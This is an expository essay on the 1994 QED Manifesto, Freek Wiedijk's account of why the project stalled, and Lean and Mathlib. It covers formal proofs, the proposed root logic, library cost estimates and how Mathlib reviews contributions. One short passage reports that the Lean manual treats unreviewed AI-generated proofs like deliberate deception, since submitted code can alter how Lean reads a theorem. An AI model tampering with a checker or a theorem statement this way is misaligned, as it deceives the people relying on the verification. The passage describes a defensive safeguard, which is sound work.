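# The QED Manifesto and the formalization of all mathematics

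## What the 1994 QED Manifesto proposed

*The QED Manifesto*, published anonymously in 1994, proposes a public computer system that would contain all important mathematics and check every proof by machine. It calls for hundreds of mathematicians and computer scientists to build the system together. The proposal relies on formal proofs, which are stricter than the proofs mathematicians normally write.

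An ordinary proof mixes prose and symbols, and other mathematicians read it and decide whether to believe it. In a formal proof, the definitions, the statement and every step are written in an artificial language with an exact grammar, and each step must follow one of a fixed list of rules. One such rule, modus ponens, allows the step to *q* once the proof contains *p* and "*p* implies *q*". Whether a step obeys a rule depends only on the shape of the formulas, so a computer can check the whole proof without understanding the subject. Finding a proof is much harder. John Harrison's *Formal Proof* (2008) explains that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A proof assistant is a program that checks the formal proofs people write in it and often helps them find the steps.

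Here is a very small case. If a whole number *n* is even, then *m* × *n* is even for every whole number *m*. On paper one writes *n* = *k* + *k*, multiplies out, and gets *m* × *n* = *m* × *k* + *m* × *k*, which is even. A tutorial chapter titled *Introduction* gives the same argument in Lean, the proof assistant behind much of the recent work:

```
example : ∀ m n : Nat, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
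  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line states the theorem. The second names the two numbers and unpacks the assumption as *n* = *k* + *k*. The `use` line supplies *m* × *k* as the number whose double must equal *m* × *n*, `rw` replaces *n* with *k* + *k*, and `ring` does the algebra.

Each of these commands runs software that writes a piece of the actual proof, in full detail, in Lean's core logic. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks the result. According to the Lean manual, a bug in a command such as `ring` may make a proof attempt fail, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct kernel. The `ring` step also relies on facts proved earlier, such as the distributive law. A formal library stores these checked theorems, along with definitions, so that later proofs can cite them instead of starting again from the axioms.

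### Origins

Mathematicians had long known that such proofs were possible in principle, but most thought it hopeless to try writing them. Bourbaki, the French group that rewrote much of mathematics under a collective pseudonym, judged the complete formalization of mathematics "absolutely unrealizable", in a passage that Harrison quotes, because even the tiniest proof at the start of set theory would need several hundred signs. Computers can easily handle proofs of that length. In the 1970s L. S. Jutting formalized Edmund Landau's textbook construction of the real numbers, and by the early 1990s many groups had built proof checkers, nearly all incompatible with one another.

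Robert Boyer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wanted to combine this work. On 14 March 1993, Ewing "Rusty" Lusk of Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois sent an invitation from himself and Boyer to join a public mailing list about verifying "a significant body of mathematical thought" from a minimal set of logical principles. The message, which Harrison (2014) reproduces in *QED*, directed readers to a file called "manifesto" on an Argonne server. In August, Boyer told the list that the field had "a Babel's worth" of proof checkers, and that this was unlikely to appeal to funders or users.

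The QED Manifesto grew as people argued about it. An earlier draft gave five reasons for the project and answered eight objections, and the version of 15 May 1994 gives nine reasons and answers twelve objections. It appeared that year in the proceedings of CADE-12, a conference on automated deduction. The bibliography dblp lists its author as "anonymous" and places it directly after Boyer's one-page notice of a panel discussion on whether anyone should, or could, build a machine-checked encyclopedia of mathematics. Workshops at Argonne in 1994 and Warsaw in 1995 discussed the plan.

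*The QED Manifesto* was published without its writers' names. In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Wiedijk identifies Boyer as one of the main people behind the text and attributes the missing names to idealism. *The QED Manifesto* also gives a practical reason. The writers hoped that newcomers would join as principals, "even as originators", and thought that a list of founders would discourage this. Their model was Bourbaki. They put the document in the public domain, free for anyone to alter, and wanted the same for the entire QED system because they feared that disputes over copyright and patents would otherwise end the cooperation as soon as the project had any success.

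### The system and the reasons for it

Besides theorems, *The QED Manifesto* lists definitions, proofs, several logics, proof checkers, programs for symbolic and numerical computation, simulation software and tools for viewing mathematics among the system's planned contents. The system would cover what mathematicians already know. The manifesto predicts that it would be useful mainly at the last stage of research, when someone writes up a finished proof, and "perhaps possibly never" in the discovery of deep results.

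The QED Manifesto's first reason for the project was the scale of mathematics. Few mathematicians, if any, would ever understand the whole classification of the finite simple groups, or the proof that four colors suffice for any map. With QED, a researcher could search all of mathematics for a relevant result and build on it safely without mastering the mathematics behind it. The next reason was the complexity of engineering. The manifesto cited a report that the documentation of the next microprocessors might run to thousands of pages, and suggested that an airliner's specification could be ten times more complex. To reason about such designs at all, engineers would need ready-made formal mathematics, including the calculus that describes the physical world around a chip. In education, a checker could give each student the patient, step-by-step correction that otherwise takes a trained mathematician's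 time.

The *QED Manifesto* guessed that mathematicians' strongest motive would be cultural. It compared QED with the pyramids and called it a monument to truth and an antidote to relativism. A mailing list subscriber with the login name cal (1993), in *QED Manifesto – Notes and Comments*, called the cultural argument "simply wrong-headed" and expected mathematics, like physics, to keep changing its foundations.

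The argument from error is better supported. *The QED Manifesto* cites an estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 mathematical papers a year and notes that nobody knows how many are wrong or repeat earlier work. This is little evidence of error, but Harrison later supplied some cases. Alfred Kempe's faulty 1879 proof of the four color theorem stood for about a decade, and a book from the 1930s filled 130 pages with errors made by major mathematicians up to 1900. *The QED Manifesto* also says that formalization should bring out "mathlore", the small facts that specialists use constantly but nobody teaches or prints.

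### The root logic

QED was meant to be a library for all mathematicians, but they do not all accept the same principles. Constructivists, for instance, reject some uses of the law of the excluded middle (every statement is either true or false), and some logicians doubt that uncountable sets exist. Any strong logic at the base of QED would have been unacceptable to some of them. The QED Manifesto therefore proposed a "root logic" so weak that nobody could object to it and so short that its description would fit in a few pages. It suggested primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem invented.

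PRA deals with whole numbers and with functions that one can compute step by step. To define a function, one gives its value at 0 and a rule that leads from its value at *y* to its value at *y* + 1. Addition, for example, comes from two equations:

*x* + 0 = *x*

*x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1

The logic has no explicit quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). Its rules let the user replace equals by equals, substitute particular values for variables, and argue by simple induction. Even a constructivist can accept the law of excluded middle here. For example, *x* either divides *y* or does not, and one can work out which.

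This looks far too poor for modern mathematics, and the way round it is the cleverest part of the proposal. A formula is a string of characters, and one can read any string as a single large number. The same goes for a whole proof. Now take a strong theory *S*, say a set theory with all its infinite sets. To check a proof in *S*, a program only has to compare strings with the rules of *S*, which is a finite computation, so one can define it inside PRA as a function:

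check(*p*, *t*) = 1 if *p* encodes a proof in *S* of the formula *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Given an actual proof *p* of a theorem *t*, PRA can establish check(*p*, *t*) = 1 by calculation. The theorem enters the system "one level removed", because PRA asserts only that the finite object *p* is a proof of *t* in *S*, not *t* itself. Even a person who thinks set theory is nonsense can agree with that. *The QED Manifesto* gives the example of the independence of the continuum hypothesis. This result about what one set theory can prove would become a statement about a finite sequence of formulas. Nobody would want to work like this, so the software was to hide the extra level and let the user seem to be doing ordinary group theory or topology.

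The QED Manifesto suggested primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) as the root logic. Describing a logic requires defining its terms and theorems inductively, and the manifesto expressed doubt that anything weaker than PRA could do this. Induction also makes it possible to prove metatheorems, which are general facts about what a logic can prove. QED could use metatheorems to carry a theorem from one logic into another and to save space. Some proofs contain so much computation that the manifesto predicted their full text would not fit on any disk the project could afford. If someone proves once that an algorithm is always correct, the system can then accept its answers without storing every step, a technique called reflection. The manifesto did not insist on PRA, however. It discussed several alternatives and allowed more than one root logic, provided that each could check the whole system.

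The logic was also meant to be only a few pages long so that a checker for it would take only a few pages of code, which one person could understand completely. The QED Manifesto expresses the hope that many people would write such checkers independently and run each of them over the entire library. A bug in one would then be unlikely to appear in all the others. In the manifesto's view, confidence would ultimately come from mathematicians agreeing about these small programs. Lean continues this part of the plan, though its logic is much stronger than PRA. In late November 2026, a public test page listed 36 checkers for Lean, some of them variants of one another.

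The root logic met with more doubt. At the 1994 workshop, Harrison asked what the metatheorems would add. In his view, any proof that theorems of one system carry over to another would probably contain a method for translating them, so one could run that method and let the second system check the output. Writing a translator that nearly always works is far easier than proving that it always works. Peter Andrews's *Thoughts on QED* (1994) proposed starting without settling on a root logic. Anyone could register a proof system together with a program that checks its proofs, the library would accept whatever passed, and people would find out over time which systems they used. Both suggestions would have let people begin at once, while the manifesto's own route first required an efficient way to get from a weak logic to a powerful one, which it called a key unsolved problem.

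### Objections, replies and forecasts

The manifesto's writers collected the arguments against themselves and answered each one, with varying success.

*The QED Manifesto* proposes starting with "named" theorems and the material that universities commonly teach, in reply to the objection that there is too much mathematics and that people produce it faster than anyone could enter it. This is a sensible first target, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't explain how the library would ever catch up. The mailing-list critic cal made the same complaint, and added that the real question was how to get such a system started.

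The QED Manifesto also addressed the objection that formalization would take an absurd amount of labor, especially for very hard proofs. It estimated that, with the technology of the day and expert users, checking a proof would take at most ten times as long as a skilled mathematician needs to write it out at the level of an advanced undergraduate textbook, and often much less. This estimate came from conversations with people in the field, and the manifesto reported no measurements. The figure was also for textbook proofs, although the objection was mainly about extremely hard ones. In support, the manifesto cited a respectable list of results that machines had already checked, including quadratic reciprocity and Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

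One objection was that mathematicians have no incentive to help because the work is tedious. The QED Manifesto replied that the project did not need most mathematicians, and that one in a thousand would probably be enough. It argued that the work would sharpen their thinking, and that some would enjoy getting a hard theorem exactly right. Elsewhere it counted on students and on retired mathematicians with little appetite for new research. A critic, cal, rejected this, arguing that checking proofs under unfamiliar rules was clerks' work and that the computer scientists left in charge would end up trimming the mathematics to suit the software.

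*The QED Manifesto* accepted that a system of this size would contain mistakes, and asked only that it be substantially more accurate than work by hand. Short foundations and independent checkers would deal with mistakes in the proofs, but not with mistakes in the definitions. In the example about even numbers, suppose that someone mistypes the definition of "even" as "*n* = *k* for some *k*" instead of "*n* = *k* + *k* for some *k*". Every number is then even. The theorem about *m* × *n* becomes easier to prove, and every checker will accept the proof, even though the theorem no longer means anything. The manifesto states that there is "no mechanical method" to guarantee that a formula means what its user intends, and the Lean manual contains much the same warning more than thirty years later. The only remedy the manifesto offered was for experts in each field to agree that the definitions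 were right before anyone began on the proofs.

The forecasts of the tenfold limit and the tenth of one percent can be checked against later events. A third forecast is looser because it has no date. *The QED Manifesto* expects the most important and applicable results to go in first, making the system useful "in the relatively near term". It hints at the expected pace by claiming that if the people already in the field had started cooperating twenty-five years earlier, all of undergraduate mathematics and much of the first graduate year could already have been in the system by 1994.

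### Artificial intelligence and the social problem

*The QED Manifesto* proposed a system that people could build largely by hand if necessary, so the project did not depend on artificial intelligence. The manifesto welcomed any program that could help find or shorten proofs, and it criticized some existing systems for having too little automatic search. But some contributors thought the lure of AI had drawn away researchers who might have done useful work on QED. According to the manifesto, soundness does not depend on whether proofs come from "humans, dumb programs, smart programs or some combination thereof", because a simple program checks them all the same way.

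This is right in principle, but it assumes that whoever writes the proof cannot tamper with the checker or the statement. The current Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. A file submitted to Lean can contain code that runs while Lean processes it, and that code could change how Lean interprets a theorem. The manual's strictest procedure therefore compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement and has several independent kernels check the proof.

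*The QED Manifesto* called the scientific obstacles formidable but considered the "social, psychological, political, and economic" ones much greater and possibly insurmountable. Proof-checking projects tended to end when their founders moved on, and a system with hundreds of contributors would bring management problems that no small research group had faced. The greatest concern was careers, because mathematicians and computer scientists get jobs, grants and promotions for papers in major journals. An imaginary researcher in the manifesto asks why anyone should risk a future on one small part of a vast shared system. The manifesto admitted that the answer was not clear, but suggested that funding agencies and universities could perhaps find some way to reward the work.

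## Why the project stalled: Freek Wiedijk's 2007 account

The QED project never got beyond discussion. From 18 to 20 May 1994, about thirty researchers met at Argonne to discuss the manifesto's plan. According to *The QED Workshop* (Pieper 1994), virtually all of them agreed that the idea was worth pursuing. They disagreed about whether the existing proof assistants needed a common theory into which each could translate its proofs.

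Harrison, who came from Cambridge, described the confusion in an email to a colleague. Boyer presented the manifesto's plan to place every logic inside PRA, and everyone except Harrison welcomed it. That afternoon the group debated user interfaces, but Harrison and three others could not find out whether the interface would be to PRA or to one of the logics inside it. Later people argued over whether the base logic should be set theory or type theory, although the plan they had just welcomed had no preferred base logic.

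According to Pieper, the workshop concluded that QED should admit a variety of systems, rest on a common framework such as PRA, and act as a standards body. If existing projects then joined, the database would grow by itself. Piotr Rudnicki, who worked on the Polish proof assistant Mizar, was less sure. In *The workshop ended a week ago* (1994), he wrote that he could not interest a first-class mathematician in QED until it contained most of high-school mathematics, and he asked whether anybody had an idea how to add it.

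A second workshop followed in Warsaw in July 1995. Matuszewski (1995), in *QED Workshop II*, counted 28 participants, 11 of whom were attending for the second time. The computer scientist John McCarthy presented a proof in set theory that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same color. His proof included steps he thought a practical checker should accept as obvious, and he challenged the others to reproduce it in their own systems. As far as Matuszewski knew when he wrote *QED II* (1995) that December, two systems had met the challenge.

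The Warsaw meeting ended with a discussion called "Where do we go from here?" Ingo Dahn, a mathematician in Berlin, responded with a list of projects that QED should encourage. He mailed it out in August 1995, received very few replies, and sent it again in January 1996. There were no more workshops, and the mailing list tailed off. Kohlhase (2014), in *MathHub.info*, remembered the root logic as the most contentious issue and funding as never satisfactorily resolved. In 2009, Arnold Neumaier asked another mailing list about *The QED Manifesto today* and described the project as dead for over a decade.

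The project did have one useful side effect. Paulson (2026), in *Mizar*, recalls that Western researchers noticed the Mizar group's impressive library, built over decades, only once the QED discussions began.

### Too few people, and unfamiliar proofs

In a 2007 paper that he called intentionally provocative, Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University Nijmegen, gave two main reasons for the lack of progress. The more important was that very few people worked on formalization. He argued that something like QED would have existed long ago if the community had been larger.

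Wiedijk thought people stayed away because formalization had no "killer application", a use attractive enough to win them over by itself. Someone who formalizes a theorem works hard and ends up with files that look like a computer program but have no further use. The certainty that the proof is correct is welcome, but the ordinary version was already beautiful and understandable. Wiedijk also rejected the manifesto's hopes for education. In his view, a proof assistant keeps students busy, while traditional mathematics is easier and helps them understand something. He saw more promise in computer algebra. Programs such as Mathematica and Maple occasionally give wrong answers, and a system that combined their convenience with checked results might lead people to use a proof assistant without realizing it.

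Formalization is still uncommon. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) roughly estimates that at most 1% of people who practice mathematics use a proof assistant, and probably far fewer. The estimate is too rough to show whether the field has reached the one in a thousand that the manifesto described as sufficient.

Wiedijk's other reason was that formal proofs looked like source code rather than mathematics, and most mathematicians do not enjoy reading source code. He thought two common design choices made this worse. Many systems were constructive, so their users faced restrictions on the law of the excluded middle that most mathematicians never think about. Many also used procedural proofs, which are lists of commands that transform the goal until nothing is left to prove.

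The Lean proof about even numbers in the previous section is procedural. A reader who sees `rw [hk]` must work out what the formula looks like afterwards, or run Lean to find out. A declarative proof states the intermediate facts and leaves the machine to check the steps between them:

> Take *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. Then *m* × *n* = *m* × *k* + *m* × *k*. Hence *m* × *n* is even.

Mizar and Isabelle/HOL accept proofs in roughly this style, though in a more rigid language. Both also use ordinary classical logic, and Wiedijk considered them the most interesting systems for that reason. He also argued that declarative proofs should survive a change of foundations better than lists of commands written for one system, since the two systems have similar proof languages despite very different foundations.

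Georges Gonthier disagreed, holding that working procedurally is so much more efficient that the declarative style cannot compete. He had formalized the four color theorem in Coq (since renamed Rocq), which is both constructive and procedural, and Wiedijk called the result the most impressive formalization in existence. Wiedijk reports Gonthier's view in a footnote and gives no measurements for either side. Gonthier's experience is good evidence about what lets an expert finish a huge proof, but little evidence about what would attract a mathematician who has never used a proof assistant, which was part of Wiedijk's concern. Wiedijk's later paper *A Synthesis of the Procedural and Declarative Styles of Interactive Theorem Proving* (2012) proposes a method that combines the two styles.

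### What the systems could express

Wiedijk compared the systems of the time by counting how many theorems each had formalized from a list of 100 well-known ones. In March 2007 the leaders were HOL Light with 63, Coq with 38, ProofPower with 37, Mizar with 35 and Isabelle/HOL with 33. The next system, PVS, had 15. All systems together had formalized 77.

These numbers show progress since 1994, but they are a weak measure of the software. Wiedijk called the list arbitrary, and he described the HOL Light library as essentially the work of one person, John Harrison. HOL Light's lead is therefore due in good part to Harrison's persistence. The field was also divided. Of the 77 theorems, 14 had been formalized only in systems other than HOL Light, and a HOL Light user could not simply import them.

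Wiedijk then asked whether ordinary mathematics could be stated in the top five systems. He chose four statements and asked which systems could express each one well, leaving the proofs aside. He treated HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL and ProofPower as one family because they use almost the same higher-order logic (HOL).

| Statement | Mizar | HOL family | Coq |
|---|---|---|---|
| A double integral of an infinite series equals π²/6 | no | yes | yes |
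| Every field has an algebraic closure | yes | no | yes |
| Natural transformations are the morphisms of the functor category | no | no | yes |
| The proper forcing axiom implies 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₂ | yes | no | no |

The calculus statement was

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ Σₙ₌₀^∞ (*xy*)ⁿ d*x* d*y* = π²/6.

On paper the calculation takes a few lines. One integrates each term separately, gets 1/(*n* + 1)² for the *n*th term, and recognizes a famous sum. The symbols ∫ and Σ are binders, which introduce a variable (*x*, *y* or *n*) for use inside the expression. Mizar did not let users define binders, so they had to name the function at each step: first *h*(*x*, *y*, *n*) = (*xy*)ⁿ, then *g*(*x*, *y*) for the sum of *h* over *n*, then *f*(*y*) for the integral of *g* over *x*. Only then could they integrate *f*. This made long calculations very cumbersome.

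Fields were hard to handle in the HOL systems. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the rational numbers. Its algebraic closure is the smallest field containing it in which every non-constant polynomial has a root. In HOL, a user can write "for all fields whose elements belong to type *A*", where *A* stands for any type, but not "there exists a type *A* and a field whose elements belong to it". The theorem that every field has an algebraic closure needs the second form, because the closure may require new elements. The user has to construct a suitable type by hand and include that construction in the statement. The same field may also appear over many different types, and moving between the copies takes more work.

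Category theory raises a similar problem. A category consists of objects and the maps between them, such as all groups and the maps that preserve their multiplication. The collection of all groups is too large to be a set, but Mizar builds everything from sets. Its users therefore had to restrict themselves to "small" categories or to a chosen universe of sets, and their theorems would not apply to the category of all groups. Wiedijk found this unacceptable because mathematicians use such categories all the time.

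Coq handled these three statements because it has dependent types, which are types that can depend on values, so "a field" and "a vector of length *n*" can both be types. It failed on set theory. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, 2^ℵ₀ is the size of the set of real numbers, and ℵ₂ is the third infinite size. The proper forcing axiom, an additional axiom, settles how these sizes compare. Wiedijk had never seen anyone formalize ℵ₀ and ℵ₂ in a proof assistant based on type theory.

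Coq did best of the three on this test, and the statement it failed is the most specialized. Wiedijk admitted that most mathematicians would not know the axiom. Mizar passed two and the HOL family only one, even though he had singled out Mizar and Isabelle/HOL for their style. So the test supports his view that no system was good enough, but it fits poorly with his preference for classical, declarative systems. The strength of the type system mattered more here, and Wiedijk did call dependent types essential, along with some way to treat one type as part of another.

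Wiedijk also complained about Coq's foundations. He called them baroque, and said that no paper set them out with full precision and that they changed between versions. Anyone doing ordinary mathematics in Coq had to add axioms, such as the excluded middle and the axiom of choice, and it was not clear when they had added enough. In Mizar, only the developers could add automation, so a user who knew a routine method for some class of problems could not build it into the system. Gonthier agreed with the general verdict. When Wiedijk asked him which proof assistants were state of the art, he answered that there was none yet.

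### The cost of a basic library

Even a perfect proof system would have started without a library of formalized mathematics. Wiedijk's 2002 note *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* had already estimated the labor needed to build the first useful one. He argued that it should contain what working mathematicians take for granted, since nobody wants to formalize things that everybody knows, and that people would start routinely formalizing their own work once it existed. He approximated its contents with the undergraduate curriculum, which had 12 subjects and was almost identical at the six Dutch universities he examined.

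For each subject he assumed a 400-page textbook with 3 kilobytes of text per page. To convert this into formal text he used the de Bruijn factor, the size of a formal text divided by the size of the informal text it formalizes, which had come out close to 4 in all his measurements. The labor rate was 2.5 person-years per megabyte of formal text:

12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes × 4 = 57,600 kilobytes ≈ 56 megabytes

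56 megabytes × 2.5 person-years per megabyte ≈ 140 person-years

This estimate does not include building the proof assistant. Wiedijk compared his method to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of guesses, but he thought his own numbers were based on solid experience.

The labor rate, drawn from two cases, was the least well-supported part of the estimate. A project in Nijmegen had produced a megabyte of formal text in about 3 person-years. In the Mizar library, an average article was 70 kilobytes and took about a month and a half including later revisions, or roughly 2 person-years per megabyte. Wiedijk used the middle of the two rates. The Mizar rate would have given a total of about 113 person-years and the Nijmegen rate about 169, so this uncertainty alone does not change the conclusion much. But both rates came from people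 who already knew their systems well, and newcomers would presumably have been slower.

The step from textbook pages to formal text is weaker still, because textbooks leave things out. A book on complex analysis may spend a few lines on the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Wiedijk reported that the Mizar project had been working on this theorem since 1992 and had not finished it after about 4 person-years, a third of the 12 he allowed for an entire subject. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a large-scale project to formalize mathematical literature, provides further evidence. It compared two sources of nearly equal length and found that one needed about 2.45 times as much formal text per page as the other.

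The de Bruijn factor also varies between formalizations. Researchers usually compress both texts before comparing them, so that blank lines and file formats do not distort the result. *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) reports a factor of 5.6 for a difficult recent result in combinatorics, which took 251 days to formalize. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), the formal text was slightly shorter than the original paper, which the 2026 paper attributes to good automation and a library that already contained the background material. The same paper calls a factor of 4 typical and 10 not unusual. If the labor per megabyte stayed the same, a factor of 1 would lower Wiedijk's estimate to about 35 person-years, and a factor of 10 would raise it to about 350.

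That last condition is doubtful, because a short formal proof can take a very long time to write. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) therefore proposes dividing the time it takes to discover and formalize a result by the time it takes to discover it and write it up normally. It suggests that this ratio is perhaps 10 or 100, depending on the subject and the mathematician's experience.

Wiedijk's estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, which was enough for his purpose of discouraging individuals and small groups from thinking they could do the work alone. A larger community could clearly supply the labor, since by his reckoning the Mizar library had already taken about 90 person-years. But most of its 700 articles covered more advanced topics or computer science, and nobody had worked through the standard textbooks in order.

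### One system or many

By 2007 Wiedijk thought three things had to happen. A small team with a clear focus had to build a good system itself, instead of publishing a vision and hoping others would carry it out. He gave the example of Unix, an operating system created by two people. Somebody then had to produce a basic library, starting with all of undergraduate mathematics. The community also had to find a way to keep a library well organized while many people contributed to it.

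Wiedijk considered this last problem unsolved. The Mizar library and the Archive of Formal Proofs (a collection of work by Isabelle users) had many contributors but were not coherent, and he invited readers to try finding a lemma in the Mizar library. The HOL Light library was coherent, but almost nobody besides Harrison wrote for it. Wikipedia's example suggested that a project could have both many contributors and coherence, but Wiedijk said he would believe it for mathematics when he saw it. The next section describes how the Lean community approached the problem with Mathlib.

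In his 2002 note, Wiedijk called the library much more important than the system, because people could improve a bad system or move its library to a better one. By 2007 his priorities had shifted, and he expected the library to follow naturally once a good system and a good way of organizing contributions existed. Roger Bishop Jones, replying to Neumaier in *The QED Manifesto today* (2009), doubted that a new system was needed. As far as he knew, every prover on Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems had existed at the time of QED or descended from one that had. Progress had come from continued work with those tools, and Jones thought inventing new languages would have been a distraction.

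Wiedijk predicted that one system, hopefully the best, "will kill the others". He described this as evolution and concluded that trying to make different systems exchange their mathematics was a waste of time.

Michael Kohlhase and Florian Rabe took the opposite view. In *QED Reloaded* (2016), they surveyed a decade of their group's work on languages and tools for a library that would hold mathematics from many logics, much as Andrews had proposed in 1994. *The Future of Logic* describes the problem such a library would address. The major systems have incompatible foundations, their separate communities have built overlapping libraries, and no community has the resources to develop every feature its users need. Developers of a new logic usually have to start from nothing.

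Duplicated effort is a good reason to want a single winner, but also a good reason to connect the existing systems if nobody is willing to abandon a library that took decades to build. The important question is then how much work the connections take, and Kohlhase and Rabe have tested this more thoroughly than most. In *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020), they describe five years of translating the libraries of Coq, HOL Light, IMPS, Isabelle, Mizar and PVS into one format. For each system, they first described its logic in a common framework. An expert on the system then exported its library, and Kohlhase and Rabe's software converted the output.

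They got all six libraries into the format, but with large gaps. The exports mostly contained the low-level detail that a kernel checks, without the structures that a mathematician would recognize and want to reuse. Full proofs were often too big, so for most theorems the exports recorded only which earlier results the proof used. Checking the exports could also miss serious errors. For example, if a bug emptied every theorem file, all of them would still pass. The work was hard and usually produced only one paper per system, so few researchers had a reason to do it. Kohlhase and Rabe still consider such translations essential, but they write that merging libraries "can hardly even be attempted" with existing methods. Their view of the costs is much closer to Wiedijk's than their disagreement with him would suggest.

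Wiedijk also did not want to commit mathematics to one foundation forever. He thought it arrogant to assume that anyone already knew the best one, and he hoped that a library could remain usable after the logic beneath it was redesigned.

Wiedijk gave no date for QED. The Dutch logician Henk Barendregt used to ask people when they expected it, and their answers ranged from "it already is here!" to "in about fifty years". Barendregt told Wiedijk that people became more pessimistic as they gained experience with formalization. Wiedijk had plenty of experience himself, but he expected that mathematicians would one day formalize most of their proofs routinely, and sooner than people then thought.

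## Lean, Mathlib and the large formalizations led by people

Leonardo de Moura began writing Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, six years after Wiedijk called for a small team to build a better proof assistant. Mathlib dates from 2017, when the developers moved most of Lean's mathematics into a separate library. Kevin Buzzard (2022) recalls in *What is the point of computers?* that Mathlib then held groups, rings, topological spaces, the rational numbers and little else. Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, was one of several mathematicians who joined early.

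### One logic and one set of definitions

Every expression in Lean has a type. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that the expression has the claimed type.

Lean has dependent types, like Coq, but Mathlib uses classical logic throughout. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) advises reviewers of a formal proof to run a command that lists its axioms. The list should contain at most three: the axiom of choice, an axiom that makes equivalent statements equal, and an axiom about grouping equivalent objects. The law of the excluded middle follows from them. Wiedijk had complained that Coq users could not tell when they had added enough axioms. Mathlib avoids this problem because all its users work from the same three.

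Mathlib also has a single definition each for groups and rings and a single construction of the real numbers, and a user can import them all together. Lean automatically infers that the real numbers form a field and therefore an additive group, so a theorem about groups, such as 0 + *a* = *a*, applies to them immediately.

To avoid proving the same thing several times, contributors choose very general definitions. For instance, Mathlib defines modules, which allow more general scalars than vector spaces do, and treats a vector space as a module whose scalars form a field. Some conventions surprise newcomers. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the integral of a non-integrable function is set to 0, and 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers.

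### How a contribution gets in

A contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request on GitHub. Servers compile the changed library, and programs called linters check it for known problems. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes linters for formatting, unused assumptions and unwanted dependencies between subjects, among others. One linter addresses a weakness of procedural proofs. A command such as `simp`, which simplifies a formula using facts from the library, may give a different result after somebody adds a new fact. If the next command expects an exact formula, the proof breaks. The linter warns authors when they put a command like `simp` before one that expects an exact formula.

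Then people review the change. The kernel has already checked the proofs, so they can concentrate on whether the definitions are right, whether the theorem is general enough, and whether it belongs where the author put it. Anyone may comment. In August 2026, Rothgang counted 32 designated reviewers, who can recommend accepting a change, and 28 maintainers, who make the final decision. About a third of accepted changes had a reviewer's recommendation first.

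Later contributors often rewrite existing code. Mathlib used to have a separate definition for each combination of an algebraic structure with an ordering, such as ordered groups and linearly ordered groups, and searching through them slowed Lean down. Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the ordering, and the whole library compiled 6% faster. When somebody renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning. Rewriting can also improve old mathematics. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, quotes Riccardo Brasca on a new theorem that made a common assumption unnecessary. A linter could then flag every later theorem that no longer needed the assumption, which nobody could do for fifty years of papers.

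The community moved all of Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, a new and incompatible language. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated as much as it could, and others repaired the output. They finished porting about a million lines in 2023, after ten months, and left more than 5,000 notes about awkward workarounds. Wiedijk had hoped that a library could survive a redesign of the system beneath it. Mathlib survived this one, although Lean's logic changed much less than its language.

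In August 2026, Rothgang reported that Mathlib had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors. Mathlib had 1.9 million lines of code in 2025, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) gives a figure of 2.5 million for October 2026.

Mathlib's review process has not kept up with submissions. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025, or roughly 50 per maintainer. Xie, Liu and Zhang still called human review the bottleneck in *MathlibPR* (May 2026). They tested whether language models could help and found that the models struggled to distinguish changes that were ready to merge from changes that compiled but needed more work or were never merged.

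### Wiedijk's test, nearly twenty years later

Lean met Wiedijk's first requirement, a good system from a small team. His second was a library of all undergraduate mathematics. In *QED manifesto revisited*, a February 2020 post on the Lean chat forum, Buzzard said that Wiedijk had asked him how much first- and second-year material was missing, and that the biggest gap was complex analysis. By November 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mathlib covered most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial portion of graduate mathematics. The second requirement is therefore nearly met, though Min, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that some standard undergraduate topics are still absent.

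Wiedijk was most doubtful about the third, a library that stays well organized with many contributors. Mathlib is the best evidence so far that this is possible. It depends on a few dozen people to read every contribution before it goes in, whereas Wikipedia publishes changes first and lets others correct them later. This review is also why Mathlib has a queue of contributions waiting.

Lean can express all four of the statements Wiedijk used to compare systems. The calculus statement looks much as it does on paper:

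```
∫ y in (0:ℝ)..1, ∫ x in (0:ℝ)..1, ∑' n : ℕ, (x * y) ^ n = Real.pi ^ 2 / 6
```

Here `(0:ℝ)` means the real number 0, and `∑'` is an infinite sum. Unlike in Mizar, users don't have to name a function at each stage. The inner integral is infinite when *y* = 1, and Mathlib assigns it the value 0. This doesn't change the outer integral, because a single value of *y* contributes nothing to it.

The theorem that every field has an algebraic closure is also short:

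```
∀ (K : Type) [Field K], ∃ (L : Type) (_ : Field L) (_ : Algebra K L), IsAlgClosure K L
```

The part beginning with `∃ (L : Type)` means that a suitable type exists, which the HOL systems could not express. `Algebra K L` makes *L* an extension of *K*.

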